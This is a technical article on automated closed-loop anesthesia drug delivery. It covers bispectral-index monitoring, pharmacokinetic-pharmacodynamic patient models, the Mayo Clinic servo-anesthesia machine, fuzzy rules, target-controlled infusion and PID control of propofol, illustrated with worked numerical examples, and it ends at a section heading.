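# Automated anesthesia drug delivery, from PID and model-predictive controllers to reinforcement learning, and the safety demands on learned controllers

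## General anesthesia as a control problem

In automated anesthesia drug delivery, a machine measures an anesthetic's effect on a patient and adjusts the dose itself. Engineers call this closed-loop control because the measured effect feeds back into the next dose. They have worked on it since 1950, with controllers that range from a few fixed rules to programs that learn to dose by trial and error on simulated patients. The structure of the task has stayed the same, and most of the difficulty comes from the patient, the drug and the sensor.

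Emery Brown, an anesthesiologist and statistician at Harvard and MIT, lists four components of general anesthesia in Harvard Medicine Magazine's *What Happens to the Brain Under Anesthesia*: the patient is unconscious, feels no pain, forms no memories and does not move. The anesthesiologist has to produce these effects while keeping the patient physiologically stable, then reverse them after surgery. No single drug does all of this well. Propofol, a short-acting intravenous drug, causes unconsciousness but does not relieve pain. An opioid such as remifentanil blunts the response to surgery, and a muscle relaxant produces paralysis. Anesthesiologists call the suppression of consciousness alone "hypnosis" and its degree "depth of hypnosis".

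Most research on automation has concentrated on hypnosis with propofol, largely for reasons of measurement. *Models for control of intravenous anesthesia* (Soltesz, van Heusden and Dumont, 2020) compares the components of anesthesia from an engineer's point of view. Muscle relaxation is the easiest to control, since a device can stimulate a nerve and grade the twitches, and surgery hardly disturbs the result. Pain is the hardest, because no monitor of the pain response in unconscious patients is widely accepted. For hypnosis, several commercial monitors use the electroencephalogram (EEG), the electrical activity of the brain recorded at the scalp. Propofol is also well suited to automation because it acts and wears off quickly, so a change in the infusion shows in the patient within minutes.

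A closed loop for hypnosis has four parts. The sensor is an EEG monitor that reduces the brain's activity to one number. The controller, a computer program, compares that number with a target set by the anesthesiologist and converts the difference into an infusion rate. A syringe pump delivers propofol into a vein at that rate. The patient is the fourth part. The drug spreads through the body, some of it reaches the brain, and the EEG changes, which changes the number. The cycle repeats every few seconds. Target-controlled infusion omits the sensor, so the pump follows a model of an average patient and receives no feedback. The pump causes the least difficulty of the four parts. Soltesz and colleagues put its delay at tens of milliseconds, whereas the sensor and the patient add delays of tens of seconds to minutes.

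### What the sensor measures

The usual sensor output is the bispectral index (BIS), which the US Food and Drug Administration approved for monitoring in 1996. It runs from 0, when the brain shows no electrical activity, to 100, when the patient is awake. The review *Research progress on the depth of anesthesia monitoring based on the electroencephalogram* gives 40 to 60 as the range for surgery.

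As anesthesia deepens, EEG waves become slower and taller. BIS tracks this change by combining the signal's strength at different frequencies, features of its shape over time, and a bispectral term, which measures how closely the phases of pairs of frequencies are coupled. The developers chose and weighted these features by matching EEG recordings to a database of behavioral assessments of sedated people. The exact formula is proprietary. Because BIS is based on a statistical correlation with behavior, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, recommend treating it as a probabilistic indicator of hypnotic depth rather than an absolute one. For example, natural sleep can also lower BIS, and volunteers in closed-loop experiments have sometimes fallen asleep.

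Electrical signals from the muscles of the face and eyes overlap the faster EEG frequencies and can raise BIS in a patient whose hypnosis has not changed. The randomized trial *Effects of neuromuscular blockade reversal on bispectral index and frontal electromyogram* found that both the muscle signal and BIS rose when anesthetists reversed the muscle relaxant under a steady dose of desflurane, an inhaled anesthetic. The trial had no unreversed group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In a closed loop, a controller would respond to such a rise by giving more propofol. *Time delay of the qCON monitor and its performance during state transitions* summarizes the objections of critics who suspect that these indices can also err in the opposite direction and miss episodes of awareness in paralyzed patients.

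Power lines, overhead lights and electrocautery (the surgeon's electric cutting tool) add further interference. Researchers often model the noise that remains after the monitor's filtering as random, with a standard deviation of 3 BIS points, so about a third of readings fall more than 3 points from the true value. Some of the variability carries information. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that rapid fluctuation in BIS predicts a bodily response to painful stimuli, which suggests a shortage of opioid. Because propofol is not a painkiller, they concluded that a propofol controller should ignore those fluctuations.

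Filtering noise delays the monitor's reading. The monitor that Moore and colleagues used averages over 15 or 30 seconds, as the user chooses, and computation adds more delay. *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia*, a review, describes experiments in which Zanner and co-workers replayed recorded EEG into BIS and rival monitors and timed how long the displayed number took to catch up. The delays between a suppressed EEG and the waking state averaged from 26 to 106 seconds. With simulated signals, they ranged from 14 to 155 seconds. The delays also differed between rising and falling readings, so one fixed offset cannot correct for them.

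*A novel spectral entropy-based index for assessing the depth of anaesthesia* reports a longer delay: BIS trailed by 158 seconds on average in 14 patients moving from deep to moderate anesthesia. That delay was measured against the developers' own competing index, so it is weaker evidence than the replay experiments. Monitors can be designed to respond faster. Soltesz and colleagues describe the NeuroSense, which was built for closed-loop control and responds like two successive smoothing filters, each with a time constant of 8 seconds. Its lag is short and also constant, which is more useful to an engineer designing a controller.

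### A model of the patient

Engineers need equations that predict a BIS value from an infusion rate, both to design a controller and to test one without risk to anyone. The standard equations combine pharmacokinetics (PK), which describes how the drug spreads through the body and leaves it, with pharmacodynamics (PD), which describes the effect of a given concentration.

The pharmacokinetic half treats the body as three connected compartments. Propofol enters the central one, which represents the blood. From there it moves into a compartment of tissues that take it up quickly, such as muscle, and another that takes it up slowly, such as fat. It also moves back. Only the central compartment eliminates drug. If C1, C2 and C3 are the three concentrations, u the infusion rate and V1 the central volume, then

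dC1/dt = u/V1 − (k10 + k12 + k13)·C1 + k12·C2 + k13·C3

dC2/dt = k21·(C1 − C2)

dC3/dt = k31·(C1 − C3)

Each k is a rate constant, the fraction of drug that moves per minute, and k10 is the rate constant for elimination. The volumes are mathematical conveniences, and in many drug models some exceed the volume of the human body.

These three equations predict the concentration in blood, but the effect on the brain lags behind it. To account for the lag, pharmacologists add a notional fourth compartment, the effect site, so small that it takes no noticeable amount of drug from the blood. Its concentration, Ce, drifts toward that of the blood at a speed set by one constant, ke0:

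dCe/dt = ke0·(C1 − Ce)

With ke0 at 0.349 per minute and a constant blood concentration, the gap between blood and effect site halves about every two minutes.

The last step converts concentration into BIS. Small amounts of drug do almost nothing, a middle range does a great deal and further increases add little, so the curve has the shape of an S:

BIS = E0 − Emax·C^h / (C50^h + C^h)

Here C is the effect-site concentration, E0 the reading without drug, Emax the largest fall the drug can produce, C50 the concentration that produces half of that fall, and h the steepness of the curve.

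A single dose shows how the pieces fit. Suppose an adult receives 100 mg of propofol at once, and take a central volume of 16 liters, so that the blood concentration starts at 6.25 µg/mL. Suppose too that drug leaves the blood at a combined rate k of 0.27 per minute and, to keep the arithmetic short, that none returns from the tissues. (Both figures are round numbers for illustration.) The effect-site concentration then follows

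Ce = 6.25 · ke0/(ke0 − k) · (e^(−k·t) − e^(−ke0·t))

Soltesz and colleagues quote these constants for the drug's effect in a nominal adult: ke0 = 0.349 per minute, C50 = 2.65 µg/mL and h = 2.561. We use them here and set both E0 and Emax to 100.

| Minutes after dose | Blood (µg/mL) | Effect site (µg/mL) | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 4.77 | 1.60 | 78 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 2.35 | 58 |
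| 3.25 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 51 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 2.06 | 66 |

The blood concentration peaks before BIS begins to fall. BIS is lowest after three and a quarter minutes, when the blood and effect-site concentrations cross. By then the blood concentration has fallen to less than half its peak. In a real patient, BIS would have recovered less by the sixth minute because some drug returns from the tissues.

The curve also makes the effect of a dose depend on the patient's current effect-site concentration. With the same constants, raising that concentration by 0.5 µg/mL lowers BIS by about 6 points from a starting value of 0.5 µg/mL, 11 points from 2.65 and 3 points from 5.

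Opioids shift the whole curve. Propofol and the opioid remifentanil reinforce each other, so a patient who receives both needs less propofol for the same BIS. The simplest model that Soltesz and colleagues review divides each drug's concentration by its own C50, giving vp for propofol and vr for remifentanil, and uses vp + vr + α·vp·vr as the input to the S-curve. The constant α sets how far this input exceeds the sum of vp and vr. Without remifentanil, the formula reduces to vp.

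### How far patients differ from the model

Moore and colleagues simulated the same bolus (a dose given all at once) in three patients who were identical except for ke0, using the compartments above and a dose-effect curve fitted to data from 18 volunteers. With ke0 at 0.17 per minute, BIS fell to 64.3. It fell only to 76.5 with ke0 a quarter lower, and to 54.4 with ke0 a quarter higher, because a faster exchange lets more drug reach the effect site before the blood concentration falls sharply. The same dose can therefore bring one patient into the surgical range and leave another lightly sedated. The timing of the lowest reading would do little to distinguish these patients, since all three readings came within 25 seconds of one another, between 2.42 and 2.83 minutes.

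The assumed variation of a quarter either way is also modest. In the 18 healthy volunteers behind the figure of 0.17, individual values ranged from 0.08 to 0.25. Published averages disagree even more. The two most widely used propofol models, Schnider and Marsh, have ke0 values of 0.459 and 0.26, and a later modification of the Marsh model uses 1.2. Part of the disagreement is an artifact, because ke0 is fitted alongside a particular set of compartments and a particular monitor, and its value compensates for errors in both. The review *Use of Intra-Operative EEG Monitoring for Nociception Balance Quantification* describes work by Sahinovic and colleagues on another EEG monitor, the qCON, in which adding an explicit lag of 50 to 55 seconds made estimates of C50 depend less on the choice of monitor.

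The population models are based on little data from the conditions in which a controller needs them. For the Schnider model, volunteers received a bolus, then nothing for an hour, then a constant infusion for an hour. Only three blood samples, taken one, two and four minutes after the bolus, fall within the time that induction of anesthesia normally takes. The model fits well during the constant infusion but poorly after the bolus and after rate changes, which a closed-loop controller makes continually.

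The model can be only partly fitted to each patient at the start of the operation, because induction is a single large change in input, which is too little to separate the constants. Soltesz and colleagues show that a longer delay and a different steepness h can explain the same recording almost equally well. A good fit also doesn't guarantee a correct model. They describe a study of 34 children in which a model with a single lag matched the induction data better than the full compartment model did, yet implied that holding a child at half of the maximum effect would take 421 µg/kg/min of propofol, against 110 from the compartment model. A feedback controller can tolerate such an error because it keeps correcting the dose from the measured BIS. Without feedback, a pump using the single-lag model would deliver nearly four times the dose given by the compartment model.

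Age, weight, sex and illness explain some of the variation between patients but leave much of it unexplained. Each patient also changes during an operation, so even an accurate individual model stays accurate for only a limited time.

### Delay, disturbance and one-sided control

The lag in the patient and the lag in the monitor add up. Moore and colleagues put the interval between an infusion and its effect at more than two minutes in some conditions, and it varies with the rate of infusion. A controller that reacts only to the present error will tend to give too much drug. In the worked example above, BIS stands at 78 after one minute. It will fall another 27 points with no further drug, but because 78 is still above the target, the controller keeps infusing. BIS then overshoots the target, the controller stops, BIS climbs back past the target, and the oscillation can continue.

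Overshoot is hard to correct because a pump can add propofol but cannot remove it. Once BIS is too low, the controller can only stop the infusion and wait for the body to redistribute and break down the drug. How long that takes depends on the history of the infusion. After several hours, propofol stored in the tissue compartments flows back into the blood, so the concentration falls more slowly than after a single dose. The context-sensitive half-time is the time the blood concentration takes to fall by half after a given infusion stops.

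An incision or the placing of a breathing tube can push a patient toward waking at a propofol concentration that was adequate a minute earlier. The controller has no advance notice of these disturbances. Soltesz and colleagues show recordings from patients under closed-loop control. In one, placing the breathing tube raised the depth reading for about a minute. In another, sustained stimulation led the controller to double the estimated effect-site concentration for about 15 minutes, while the patient's blood pressure rose. The first kind of disturbance ends before extra propofol can do much, so the drug takes effect when the patient no longer needs it. The second kind calls for a response, although the rise in blood pressure suggests that an opioid might have been better than more propofol. A controller that receives only BIS cannot distinguish the two at the onset.

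### Too little and too much

Underdosing can lead to accidental awareness, in which a patient becomes conscious during surgery and remembers it afterwards. Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on how investigators ask. The Fifth National Audit Project, a survey of the United Kingdom and Ireland, counted cases that patients reported unprompted and found 1 in 19,600 general anesthetics, according to the review *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness*. Studies that asked every patient a structured set of questions after surgery have consistently found about 1 in 1,000, or more. Some of the gap must come from patients who remember something but do not volunteer it.

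Accidental awareness is both more common and more harmful in paralyzed patients. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) reports that the rate in the audit was 1 in 8,000 with muscle relaxants and 1 in 136,000 without them. Psychological trauma followed only in patients who had received a relaxant. They found the inability to move more distressing than any pain, described a feeling of entombment, and in some cases developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Because a paralyzed patient cannot warn anyone by moving, an automatic system must rely more on the EEG number, yet critics trust that number least in paralyzed patients.

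In the most recent large trial, *Total Intravenous vs Volatile Inhalational Anesthesia for Major Noncardiac Surgery*, Jhanji, Booth and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 2,500 patients aged 50 or over in 49 British hospitals to a propofol infusion or an inhaled anesthetic. Two patients had certain or probable awareness, both among the 1,253 in the propofol group, or about 1 in 630. These cases arose even though anesthetists used depth monitoring more often in that group (90.6 percent of patients, compared with 49.5 percent in the other). But two cases are very few, and if the anesthetic made no difference, both would still fall in the propofol group by chance about one time in four.

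Too much propofol lowers blood pressure and depresses breathing. During major surgery a ventilator usually takes over the breathing, which leaves blood pressure as the main concern, especially in elderly, injured and critically ill patients. In some of them, a dose large enough to ensure unconsciousness may also destabilize the circulation. Soltesz and colleagues note that elderly patients may need a slower induction for this reason. Low blood pressure has no single incidence figure comparable to those for awareness, because its frequency depends on the threshold chosen and how long the pressure must stay below it. Observational research has also linked deep anesthesia, with BIS under 45, to complications after surgery. Moore and colleagues regarded the causal claim as unproven, and sicker patients may reach low BIS values on ordinary doses.

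### Scoring a controller

Studies of closed-loop anesthesia mostly report the same few scores, which start from the performance error of each BIS reading:

PE = 100 × (BIS − target) / target

The median performance error (MDPE) is the median of these values in one patient. It measures bias, and a positive value means the patient was less deeply anesthetized than intended. The median absolute performance error (MDAPE) ignores the sign and measures the typical size of the error. Wobble is the median distance of the individual errors from the patient's MDPE, so it measures how much the error varied. Time in range is the percentage of readings within a band around the target. Some studies use a band of 10 BIS points on either side of the target and others use 5, so their percentages are not comparable.

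For example, five readings of 44, 48, 51, 55 and 62 against a target of 50 have errors of −12, −4, 2, 10 and 24 percent. The median error, or MDPE, is 2 percent. The absolute errors, in order, are 2, 4, 10, 12 and 24 percent, so the MDAPE is 10 percent. The errors differ from the MDPE by 0, 6, 8, 14 and 22 percentage points, so wobble is 8 percent. Time in range is 80 percent if the range is within 10 points of the target, which includes four of the five readings, and 60 percent if it is within 5 points, which includes three.

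If the 62 were a 90, the reading of a patient who may well be awake, MDPE, MDAPE, wobble and both versions of time in range would not change. Medians resist outliers, which helps when a stray reading comes from electrical noise but hides the problem when it comes from the patient. The scores also depend on the target, since an error of 5 points is 12.5 percent of a target of 40 but 8.3 percent of a target of 60. Some studies, including that of Moore and colleagues, compute these scores only for the steady period after induction, which leaves out the minutes when the patient receives the largest doses.

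It is unknown whether a better score means a better outcome for the patient. Moore and colleagues found no research linking particular scores to patient outcomes, and nothing to show how much better an MDPE of 5 percent is than one of 10 percent. They set their performance goals by aiming to beat published results. The evidence for using BIS to guide anesthesia is also mixed. Monitoring has reduced awareness in some trials, but its effect on delirium and cognitive decline after surgery is disputed.

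## The first automatic systems, 1950 to the 1990s

### The Mayo Clinic's servo-anesthesia

The first closed-loop anesthesia machine came from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. *The Quest for Anesthetic Depth* (Spittler, Bacon and Perkins, 2002) traces it to the anesthesiologist Albert Faulconer and his colleague Reginald Bickford, who led the engineering. Around 1950 they were recording EEGs during operations, and they sorted the traces under ether into seven successive patterns, the last of them electrical silence. Faulconer found that the EEG was more depressed at higher concentrations of ether in arterial blood, so the brain's total electrical output seemed usable as a measure of anesthetic depth.

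Their machine recorded the EEG from one pair of electrodes, at the front and back of the head. A circuit summed the voltage over time and emitted pulses in proportion to the total. The pulses drove a stepping relay, a switch that advances one notch at a time, and the relay made a syringe pump deliver a fixed small dose. The pump injected Pentothal, a barbiturate, into a vein, or ether into the tubing that carried gas to the patient. The more active the EEG, the more often the pump delivered a dose. The operator set the depth of anesthesia by changing the amplification of the signal. Bickford (1951) presented the idea to electrical engineers in *The use of feedback systems for the control of anesthesia* and compared its principle to the governor on James Watt's steam engine.

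The scheme works only where more drug reduces the brain's electrical output. EEG waves first grow taller as a patient loses consciousness, so over that range the system could give more drug to a patient who was already more deeply anesthetized. Output falls reliably only at greater depth, during burst suppression, when bursts of activity alternate with near silence. The Mayo group deliberately kept patients at this depth, which is unnecessarily deep by modern standards, because muscle relaxants were not yet routine and the anesthetic alone had to keep patients still.

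In animals, the machine held a chosen level for two to three days without human help. In 1950 the group reported using it in 50 patients having major abdominal surgery. William Estes, a surgeon who had watched it, called it "most uncanny and dramatic" and described a little click every few seconds as each dose went in. Donald Soltero, Faulconer and Bickford published a fuller clinical account in 1951. The group argued that the machine could hold a steadier level because the EEG showed a change in depth many seconds before an anesthetist could notice it. However, the drug still takes time to act, so earlier detection does not guarantee steadier control.

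Bibian, Ries and colleagues (2003), in *Clinical Anesthesia and Control Engineering*, classify the machine as on-off control and attribute its oscillations to that method. The label fits loosely because, although each dose was all or nothing, the doses came faster as the signal grew, which is closer to proportional control. They also note that the machine was sensitive to electrical interference and that the patients received no opioids, which limits its relevance to current practice.

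The reason the work lapsed is uncertain. Citing a Mayo anesthesiologist, Spittler and colleagues suggest that the machine needed constant supervision and adjustment, and that new drugs arrived, especially muscle relaxants. Relaxants keep even a lightly anesthetized patient still, so there was less reason to deepen anesthesia toward EEG silence. A few others continued the work. In 1957 Bellville and Attura described a similar controller for the gas cyclopropane but presented no results. Cosgrove later used the EEG's power spectrum to control thiopental (the generic name for Pentothal) in rabbits, as reported in *Automatic Feedback Controlled Anesthesia*.

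### Schwilden's model-based feedback

The next substantial work in humans came from Bonn in the 1980s and added a model of the drug, which the Mayo machine lacked. In *Closed-loop Feedback Control of Methohexital Anesthesia by Quantitative EEG Analysis in Humans*, Schwilden, Schüttler and Stoeckel (1987) used methohexital, a short-acting barbiturate, and targeted a median EEG frequency of 2 to 3 Hz. The median frequency divides the signal's power in half and falls as slow waves become dominant.

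The controller began with average PK/PD constants and calculated an infusion that should bring an average person to the target. It then used the measured EEG to fit the model to the individual. Neckebroek, De Smet and Struys (2012) write in *Automated Drug Delivery in Anesthesia* that the controller adapted the pharmacokinetic part of the model. Bibian and colleagues add that it adapted the model only when the measured value strayed too far from the target.

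A simplified version with a single correction factor shows the logic. Let f0 be the median frequency without drug, and let the S-shaped curve run down to zero. Solving it for concentration gives

C = C50 · ((f0 − f)/f)^(1/h)

Suppose f0 is 10 Hz, C50 is 4 µg/mL and h is 2. The target of 2.5 Hz then requires 6.9 µg/mL, and the controller infuses enough to produce that concentration in an average person. If the EEG settles at 4 Hz instead, the formula gives 4.9 µg/mL, so this person is responding as if only 71 percent of the predicted drug were present. The update multiplies the model's predicted concentrations by 0.71, which makes the next calculated infusion 1.41 times as large.

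The measurement cannot show why the prediction failed, because a volunteer who eliminates the drug quickly and one whose brain is less sensitive to it can both produce a reading of 4 Hz. If the controller raises the elimination constant for the second volunteer, it can reach the right steady infusion rate but will mispredict how fast the drug wears off.

Schwilden and colleagues tested the system in 13 volunteers for two hours each. It kept 11 of them satisfactorily anesthetized, meaning they did not respond to spoken commands or touch, and 75 percent of median-frequency readings fell within the target range. After the infusion stopped, the volunteers took a median of 20.6 minutes (range 10.7 to 44.5) to open their eyes on command. The researchers applied sounds and touches at random about every minute and a half. Bibian and colleagues note that volunteers drifted into natural sleep without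 such stimulation. The trial showed that the model could adapt to individuals, but it did not test the model's response to an incision because nobody had surgery.

The group then controlled propofol in 11 volunteers, the opioid alfentanil in 11 patients and the inhaled anesthetic isoflurane in 25. In a later experiment on seven rats, reported in *EEG-controlled closed-loop dosing of propofol in rats*, Tzabazis, Ihmsen and colleagues had to modify the median frequency to allow for spikes and burst suppression. The original measure was therefore least reliable in deep anesthesia, where an error could lead to an overdose.

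### On-off control and dosing rules

A controller can also work from rules, without equations to model the patient. The simplest such controller uses on-off, or relay, control, like a household thermostat. It runs the pump while BIS is above the target and stops it when BIS falls below. Neckebroek and colleagues report that severe oscillation limited this approach in the early systems.

A simulation using the round constants from the previous section's single-dose example shows how large the oscillation can be. The pump gives 32 mg of propofol a minute when it is on, the target BIS is 50, and the monitor lags by 30 seconds. BIS reaches 50 after about four minutes, but the pump runs for another half-minute, and by then the blood holds much more drug than the brain, so BIS falls to about 32. It takes more than four minutes to return to 50, and because the pump restarts late, it climbs to 58.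 It then swings between roughly 40 and 57 about every six minutes. The simulation leaves out surgery and measurement noise, and the patient's response is exactly average.

If-then rules allow smaller corrections. *Robotic Anesthesia* (Hemmerling, Taddei and colleagues, 2011) describes a rule used in a French closed-loop system that adjusts only remifentanil when BIS is slightly off target and both remifentanil and propofol when it is further off. In a simpler, invented table for propofol alone, BIS is "light" above 55 and "on target" from 45 to 55. Its trend is "falling" if BIS is dropping by more than 2 points a minute and "steady" if it is changing more slowly.

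| BIS | Trend | Change in infusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| On target | Steady | None |
| On target | Falling | −20% |
| Light | Steady | +30% |
| Light | Falling | None |

A BIS reading of 56 that is falling by 1 point a minute counts as light and steady, so the infusion rate rises by 30 percent. At a reading of 55, the rate would stay the same. With measurement noise of 3 points, a patient whose true BIS is 53 would produce a reading above 55 about one time in four, and the pump would respond to noise.

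Fuzzy logic smooths these boundaries. Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues (2019), in *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems*, define it as if-then rules whose verbal conditions become continuous membership functions. A reading can then be partly light and partly on target. Suppose membership in "light" rises evenly from 0 at a BIS of 50 to 1 at 60, while membership in "on target" falls from 1 to 0. Suppose too that "falling" rises from 0 for an unchanging BIS to 1 for a drop of 4 points a minute, and "steady" does the reverse. The same reading of 56, falling by 1 point a minute, is 0.6 light, 0.4 on target, 0.75 steady and 0.25 falling. Multiplying the two memberships in each rule gives its weight:

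| Rule | Weight | Change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target, steady | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | None | 0 |
| On target, falling | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | −20% | −2% |
| Light, steady | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | +30% | +13.5% |
| Light, falling | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | None | 0 |

The rate rises by 11.5 percent. For a reading of 57 it would rise by 14.25 percent, so one point of noise no longer makes the difference between a large change and none.

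The great advantage of rules is that an anesthesiologist who knows no control theory can read the table and change a line they disagree with. Reading it can also expose gaps, such as the lack of a rule here for a BIS of 42 or for a rising BIS. Covering three levels of BIS and three trends would take nine rules. Adding three levels of blood pressure and three of heart rate would bring the total to 81, which makes the rules hard to check for consistency.

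Even a complete table can fail because its rules do not include the drug already given. Suppose the controller applies the fuzzy rules every 5 seconds, and the reading barely moves because the first increase has not yet reached the brain. Twelve increases of 11.5 percent then multiply the infusion rate by 3.7 within a minute. Each rule looks sensible, and the fault appears only when the controller applies the rules repeatedly to a patient who responds late. Designers can add waiting times or rules that include the dosing history. CLADS, a later rule-like system, adjusts for delays in the monitor and in the drug's effect.

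Fuzzy control of anesthesia had a modest record by the end of the 1990s. Roy and co-workers used it to give halothane to six dogs and propofol to five, guided by the brain's response to sounds. Measuring that response took so much averaging that a new value was available only every three minutes. Bibian and colleagues also cite work by Linkens and others on fuzzy logic and expert systems, and conclude that differences between patients, and within one patient over time, make it very difficult to set rules in advance.

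### Target-controlled infusion

Target-controlled infusion (TCI) uses calculation to keep track of the drug already given. The anesthesiologist chooses a concentration, and the pump solves the compartment equations in reverse to find the infusion rate that should produce it.

Suppose the target is a blood concentration CT. A bolus of CT·V1 fills the central compartment to that level at once. From then on the pump must replace whatever leaves the blood. Setting dC1/dt to zero in the first compartment equation, with C1 = CT and the tissues initially empty, gives

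u(t) = CT · V1 · (k10 + k12·e^(−k21·t) + k13·e^(−k31·t))

The first term in the brackets replaces drug that the body eliminates, and it stays constant. The other two replace the net flow into the fast and slow tissues, and they shrink as the tissues fill. Take constants close to those of the Marsh model for a 70 kg adult: V1 = 16 liters and, per minute, k10 = 0.12, k12 = 0.11, k13 = 0.04, k21 = 0.055 and k31 = 0.0033. A target of 3 µg/mL then requires a bolus of 48 mg, followed by this infusion:

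| Minutes after bolus | Infusion (mg/min) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 10.7 |
| 30 | 8.5 |
| 60 | 7.5 |
| 240 | 6.6 |

A constant infusion at the first rate would eventually raise the concentration to more than twice the target, and one at the last rate would leave it below the target for much of the first hour. The pump recalculates the rate continually, so when the anesthesiologist lowers the target, it stops until the predicted concentration has fallen to the new target.

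The pump can also target the concentration at the effect site. It then gives a larger bolus, which raises the blood concentration above the target, and pauses until the blood and effect-site concentrations are equal. In the earlier single-dose example, 100 mg brought the effect site to a peak of 2.6 µg/mL, whereas reaching that concentration in the blood would take a bolus of only 42 mg.

All of this assumes a patient who matches the model. If a real patient eliminates propofol a third faster than in the model, with k10 at 0.16, the concentration during a long infusion aimed at 3 µg/mL will approach 2.25 µg/mL. On the S-curve with a C50 of 2.65, BIS will be about 60 instead of 42. A second patient with the predicted concentration but a C50 of 3.5 would also have a BIS of about 60. A third with both differences would have a BIS of about 76 and might well be awake, yet the pump would display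 3.0 µg/mL for all three.

Because the pump receives no feedback, engineers class TCI as open-loop or feed-forward control. Wahlquist points out that this leaves it vulnerable to disturbances and model errors, although an anesthesiologist who suspects either can close the loop by changing the target. Hemmerling and colleagues note that a pump controlling propofol alone does not account for the opioid.

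TCI nevertheless spread well beyond research. Gavin Kenny and Martin White developed it in Glasgow, according to a University of Otago biographical note. Groups at Stanford, Stellenbosch and Ghent wrote their own programs. Shafer, in *The Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Basis of Target Controlled Infusion*, identifies the Diprifusor, which went on sale in 1996, as the first commercial device.

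TCI also gave designers of closed loops a ready-made inner layer. In this arrangement, called a cascade, an outer controller compares the EEG reading with its target and changes the concentration requested from the TCI system, which calculates the infusion rate. Neckebroek and colleagues explain that this simplifies the outer controller's task, because the pharmacokinetic model already accounts for the drug stored in the tissues. For the patient who eliminates propofol a third faster than the model assumes, the outer controller would raise the requested concentration from 3 to about 4 µg/mL, and the true concentration would settle near 3. Kenny's group built such a cascade in the 1990s, with a proportional-integral controller as the outer layer.

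## PID control of propofol

Kenny's outer controller belongs to the family that industry uses most, PID control. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Let e be the measured BIS minus the target, so that a positive error means the patient is too lightly anesthetized. The infusion rate is then

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Suppose BIS is 60 and the target is 50. The proportional term gives propofol in proportion to the ten-point error. It cannot hold a patient at the target on its own, because it gives nothing when the error is zero. BIS would settle above the target, where the remaining error produces just enough propofol to replace what the body clears. The integral term adds up the error over time, so it keeps growing while BIS is high and ends at the maintenance rate the patient needs. The derivative term responds to the trend, adding propofol while BIS is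 climbing and holding it back while BIS is falling toward the target. Each term is multiplied by a constant called its gain.

The table below shows how the controller responds to a surgical stimulus in an invented patient who had been steady at the target on 8 mg/min. The controller updates once a minute, though real ones update every few seconds. Kp is 0.3 mg/min per BIS point, Ki adds 0.1 mg/min per point each minute, and Kd is 0.2 mg/min for each point of change per minute.

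| Minute | BIS | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Infusion (mg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 60 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 62 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 56 | 1.8 | 10.8 | −1.2 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 51 | 0.3 | 10.9 | −1.0 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 10.9 | −0.2 | 10.7 |

At the third minute BIS is still 6 points high, but the derivative term is already reducing the dose. By the fifth minute BIS is back at 50 and the pump is delivering a third more propofol than before the stimulus. That rate may be right if the stimulus continues, but it is too high if the stimulus has ended. The integral term can remove the excess only while BIS is below 50.

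Absalom, an anesthetist who built one of the early systems, simulated the effect of each gain for a thesis at the University of Cape Town. The controller corrected errors slowly when the proportional gain was low, and overshot and oscillated when it was high. Adding an integral term sped up the slow controller, and adding a derivative term steadied the oscillating one. Too much derivative gain brought back a marked overshoot when the controlled value approached the target from above.

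### Delay and windup

A high gain causes oscillation because each dose takes effect late. The table compares a low and a high gain in a simplified patient, in whom every extra 1 mg/min lowers BIS by 5 points, all at once, two minutes later. The controller uses only the integral term, so each minute it changes the infusion by a fixed multiple of the current error. That multiple is 0.05 mg/min per point for the low gain and 0.2 for the high gain. BIS starts at 70 on 4 mg/min, and 8 mg/min would bring it to 50.

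| Minute | BIS, low gain | BIS, high gain | New infusion rate, high gain (mg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 8 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 12 |
| 2 | 65 | 50 | 12 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 8 |
| 4 | 56 | 30 | 4 |
| 5 | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| 6 | 52 | 70 | 8 |
| 7 | 51 | 70 | 12 |

At high gain, the controller's first correction, to 8 mg/min, is exactly right, but its effect has not appeared a minute later, so the controller repeats it and BIS drops to 30. The swing repeats every six minutes and never dies out. With any higher gain the swings would grow until the pump reached its limits.

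Windup is a separate fault that arises because the pump cannot remove drug. For example, the first controller, without its derivative term, might start again from 8 mg/min at a BIS of 50. If BIS then drops to 35 and stays there for ten minutes, the integral term falls by 1.5 mg/min each minute. By the third minute the calculated rate is below zero and the pump has stopped, but the integral term keeps falling and reaches −7 mg/min by the tenth. If BIS then climbs to 60, the pump stays off for four more updates while the integral term recovers, even though BIS is 10 points above target and the patient is too lightly anesthetized.

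The standard remedy is to stop adding to the integral term whenever the pump is at a limit. In this example, the term would stay at 3.5 mg/min, and the first update at a BIS of 60 would give 7.5 mg/min. Copot, Neckebroek and Ionescu (2018), in *Hypnosis regulation in presence of saturation, surgical stimulation and additional bolus infusion*, simulated a related fix that builds the pump's limits into the controller. Without the fix, the depth reading undershot the target and the infusion rate settled less smoothly. Their simulated patient had no S-shaped dose-effect curve and no time delay, so the simulation demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in real patients.

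### The first clinical series

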